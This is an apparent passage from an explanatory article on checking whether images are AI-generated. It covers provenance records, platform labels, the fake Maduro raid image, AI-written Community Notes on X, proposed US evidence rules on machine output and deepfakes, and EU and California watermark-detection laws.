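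A missing record would mean more if readers had reason to expect one. For example, an agency might sign all its photographs, and 95% might reach its clients with the record intact. A picture sent under the agency's name would then be up to 20 times as likely to lack a record if it were fake as if it were genuine, so a missing record could raise a 1% suspicion to about 17%. That is a good reason to phone the agency, but not to call the picture fake. Most people see pictures only after apps have stripped the records, so it is mostly newsrooms receiving files directly that can draw this inference.

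### Who reads the indicators

A signed record helps ordinary readers only if a platform displays it and they notice it. Ide and colleagues interviewed 15 sighted people and 13 who were blind or had low vision, and watched them use selected images, videos and sound recordings on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. The study covered AI labels and creators' disclosures more than C2PA records, but TikTok uses those records to apply some of its labels.

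Both groups often overlooked the labels that platforms provide, even though these might have had a signature behind them. YouTube puts its label in the video description, and Instagram's can sit behind a three-dot menu. People paid more attention to titles, descriptions, hashtags and comments, which they were used to reading, so they relied most on text that anyone can write.

Blind and low-vision participants had fewer other cues. They relied mainly on sound and their usual assistive tools, while sighted participants also looked for distortions and odd movement. A still photograph has no sound, automated image descriptions rarely mention provenance, and the C2PA logo is visual. Ide and colleagues cite a study in which poor accessibility and design made misinformation warnings ineffective for 72.4% of visually impaired users.

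The interviews had 28 participants, too few to show how common these habits are. But they suggest that platforms should put the result in ordinary text next to the picture, where a screen reader will reach it. The wording would matter too, because earlier research cited by Ide and colleagues found that people often mistake a credible provenance record for evidence that the content is true.

### The Maduro image

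Most pictures from unknown sources arrive without a provenance record, so newsrooms also need a procedure for handling them. On 3 January 2026 an image spread worldwide that seemed to show US forces escorting the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, to a transport plane. EBU Spotlight's *How AI fakes outpaced reality in the Maduro raid* describes how members of a verification network run by the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, dealt with it.

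They used the reader for Google's SynthID watermark to identify the image as AI-made. They also found that the aircraft had impossible aerodynamics and the wrong landing gear, that the patches on the guards' uniforms matched no known military unit, that hands were distorted, and that shadows were inconsistent.

A detected watermark is strong evidence. The other checks would matter most if the watermark detector had made a mistake, as Gemini seems to have done with the White House photograph. The patches and landing gear are useful because anyone can compare them with those of real units and aircraft. The hands and shadows are weaker evidence, since people who already believe that a picture is AI-generated will find such faults easily.

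The network exposed the fake image hours before the White House released a real photograph of Maduro in custody. The capture had happened, so a newsroom that took the watermark as proof that it hadn't would have misled its audience. EBU Spotlight concludes that the first photograph of a major news event is now more likely to be fake than real. One case can't support such a general claim, and an editor who assumed this for every breaking story would reject many genuine photographs.

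The dispatch also advises people who get an inconclusive watermark result to look for cleaner copies of the image, because heavy filters or photographing a screen can keep the detector from reading the watermark. This is a sensible rule for newsrooms, since looking for a cleaner copy leads journalists back towards the source.

An article on Mondaq gives lawyers similar advice. Its writers tested software on an image they knew was AI-generated and got inconclusive results. They became more confident after forensic experts examined the image. This is weak support for the advice, because the writers tested only one image and already knew the answer.

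### AI-written notes that need human approval

X shows Grok's replies immediately, but it shows AI-written Community Notes only if enough raters of differing views approve them, as with volunteers' notes. Developers can connect a program that proposes notes on posts that enough users have flagged, and these notes are labeled as AI-written.

Li and Bakker (2026) ran such a program from November 2025 to January 2026 and describe it in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. The program used Grok to search the web and X, and GPT-5-mini to decide whether a post needed a note and, if so, write one. It declined to write a note for 29.0% of the posts because they seemed unlikely to mislead, and for 6.9% because it lacked evidence. It submitted 1,614 notes, which Li and Bakker compared with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts.

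| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Approved for display | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Rated unhelpful overall | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |

About seven in eight AI notes therefore never appeared. The lower approval rate doesn't show that the AI notes were worse, because the program had to wait for users to flag a post, and X's scoring penalises notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher on X's helpfulness scale (0.21 compared with 0.18). In that smaller sample, the difference in approval rates was not statistically significant.

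The results are less encouraging for images. The program had its largest advantage on text-only posts, and little or none on posts about AI-generated content. It could process images but had no reverse image search or watermark reader, and Li and Bakker suggest adding both.

Raters judge whether a note seems helpful, and they can be wrong. Requiring support from both political sides should block many partisan errors, but it offers less protection against mistakes that people of all views share, such as suspecting that an odd-looking but genuine photograph is AI-generated. Among ratings that found fault, people marked AI-written notes as incorrect about as often as human-written ones (24.0% and 22.6%). They marked AI-written notes as unnecessary more often, partly because the program took jokes literally.

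A note written by a person can still rely on a chatbot's check. About 2.6% of the human-written notes linked to Grok, compared with 0.4% of the AI-written ones. AI also writes a growing share of the notes. According to the headline of a May 2026 Indicator article cited by Li and Bakker, half of all notes came from eight bots. If the number of proposed notes keeps rising, the raters' time will limit how much protection their approval provides.

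### What courts ask of a machine's output

No US federal rule of evidence specifically covers AI output yet. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts amendments for the federal courts, published a proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. In May 2026 it decided not to advance the rule, but revised the text and planned further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was still more than three years from taking effect.

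The committee heard experts in Boston on 15 October. They struggled to separate AI from ordinary software, and the committee appears split, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By 3 November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

The revised draft is still a useful model for keeping an AI verdict from being treated as final. Rule 702 already requires an expert's opinion to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods. A lawyer might try to avoid that test by giving the jury a detector's printout without calling an expert. Rule 707 would apply the same standards to the printout and ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional cases, other proof could be enough, such as convincing validation tests that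 found a low error rate.

Under the draft note, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it, and whether its output is reproducible. Jurors should be told not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it. An ordinary user can reasonably rely on a tool under similar conditions, but a court can require the party offering the verdict to show that they are met.

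A second draft, Rule 901(c), deals with claims that evidence is a deepfake. A party making this claim would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated the item. The other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. The first step would protect genuine recordings from unsupported accusations.

A detector's "fake" verdict might satisfy that first step, and a judge could trust it too much. Suppose a party runs an authentic photograph through five detectors, each of which wrongly flags 5% of authentic images, with independent errors. The chance that at least one flags it is about 23%. A judge who saw only that result would be badly misled, so the party should have to disclose every tool it tried. Rule 707 might not help at this stage, because judges deciding whether evidence is admissible can generally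 consider material that the evidence rules would keep from a jury.

The committee has held back Rule 901(c) too, partly because the problem still seems rare. Only 15 of the 931 judges who answered a survey had dealt with a deepfake challenge. Fakes may be more common than challenges, since a convincing one may never draw an objection. N+'s *OpenAI y Meta Advierten al Poder Judicial de EUA* reports that OpenAI's policy adviser Shira Anderson told the October meeting she doubted that science would offer a way to detect AI-generated images in future. If she is right, courts will depend more on records and witnesses than on detectors.

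Blakes' *When The Evidence Is The Suspect* (2026) describes the Canadian case *R. v. Flett*, in which the accused claimed that Snapchat videos of them with a handgun were deepfakes. The court rejected the claim, relying partly on testimony that the videos matched the accused's appearance at the time of arrest. In the California case *Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield*, the judge noticed lip movements that didn't fit the words and odd typefaces in supposed iPhone messages, and dismissed the case. The court also suspected other exhibits but lacked the time, money and expertise to investigate them. Judges, like other people, may therefore spot poor fakes by eye but miss good ones.

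### Marks and free detection tools required by law

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's summary, it requires providers of generative AI to mark their output so that software can detect that it is AI-generated, and requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose this to their audience. A separate law, the Digital Omnibus, gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, notes that nobody has to label content generated before August. Another firm, Paul, Weiss, gives 2 February 2027 as the deadline for making watermark detection work across providers, but Ropes & Gray lists only the December extension.

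The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announces a voluntary code that adds detail to the law. Signatories must give users and researchers a way to detect their marks, usually free of charge, and present the results clearly, according to Slaughter and May. Tools that try to recognise AI content after someone has removed the mark remain optional under the code, on the grounds that they are too immature to meet the law's quality requirements. Regulators thus treat reading a mark as more reliable than judging pixels, a distinction that chatbots often fail to make in their replies.

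California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, goes further by requiring providers whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users to offer a free public detection tool. The tool must check whether the provider's *own* system made or altered an image, video or sound recording. A 2025 amendment set the starting date at 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50, and requires large platforms to show users the provenance data they find, starting in 2027.

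### Whether an official detector reduces over-trust

The case for such laws is that they give people a better way to answer one of their questions, whether AI made or edited a picture. Someone who would have asked Grok for an impression can instead use a free tool to check the picture for a company's mark. If the tool finds one, she can be nearly certain that the company's AI made or edited the picture. The test also becomes informative more often as more pictures are marked, and a shared tool that reads different companies' marks would spare her from uploading the picture to one company after another.

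The argument against these tools is that a user may misread a result of "not found". Under the Californian rule, that result can mean that another company's system made the picture. A user who gets it from ten companies' tools may feel that she has checked thoroughly, but the picture could still come from a generator that adds no mark. Knowing that the law requires the tool could make its answer seem more official, and the experiment on synthetic faces showed that a better reputation can increase reliance on a tool without any gain in accuracy. Claims with unmarked pictures may also gain undeserved credibility, as claims with unlabelled photographs did in the labelling experiment.

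Successful marking could make this worse for the most harmful fakes. Suppose the laws raise the share of all AI images with a readable mark to 80%. If a user thinks there is a 50% chance that a picture is AI-generated, finding no mark would then lower that to about 17%, and users would learn that unmarked pictures are usually real. But people who set out to deceive will often avoid the mark. If only 30% of their pictures have one, the chance should fall only to 41%, as in the earlier example. The lesson users learn becomes more misleading for deceptive pictures as the law gets more ordinary AI pictures marked.

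Both effects could occur together, with official tools making people rightly surer that marked pictures are AI-generated and wrongly surer that unmarked ones are authentic. No trial seems to have measured which effect is larger. That probably depends on the words people see when a tool finds no mark, and "No AI detected" would encourage them to treat the picture as authentic. A safer reply would be "We found no mark from our own tools. Another AI may have made this picture, and we haven't checked the caption." The EU code's requirement for clear results could naturally include such wording, and researchers could test it before millions of people learn to read "No AI detected" as "real".
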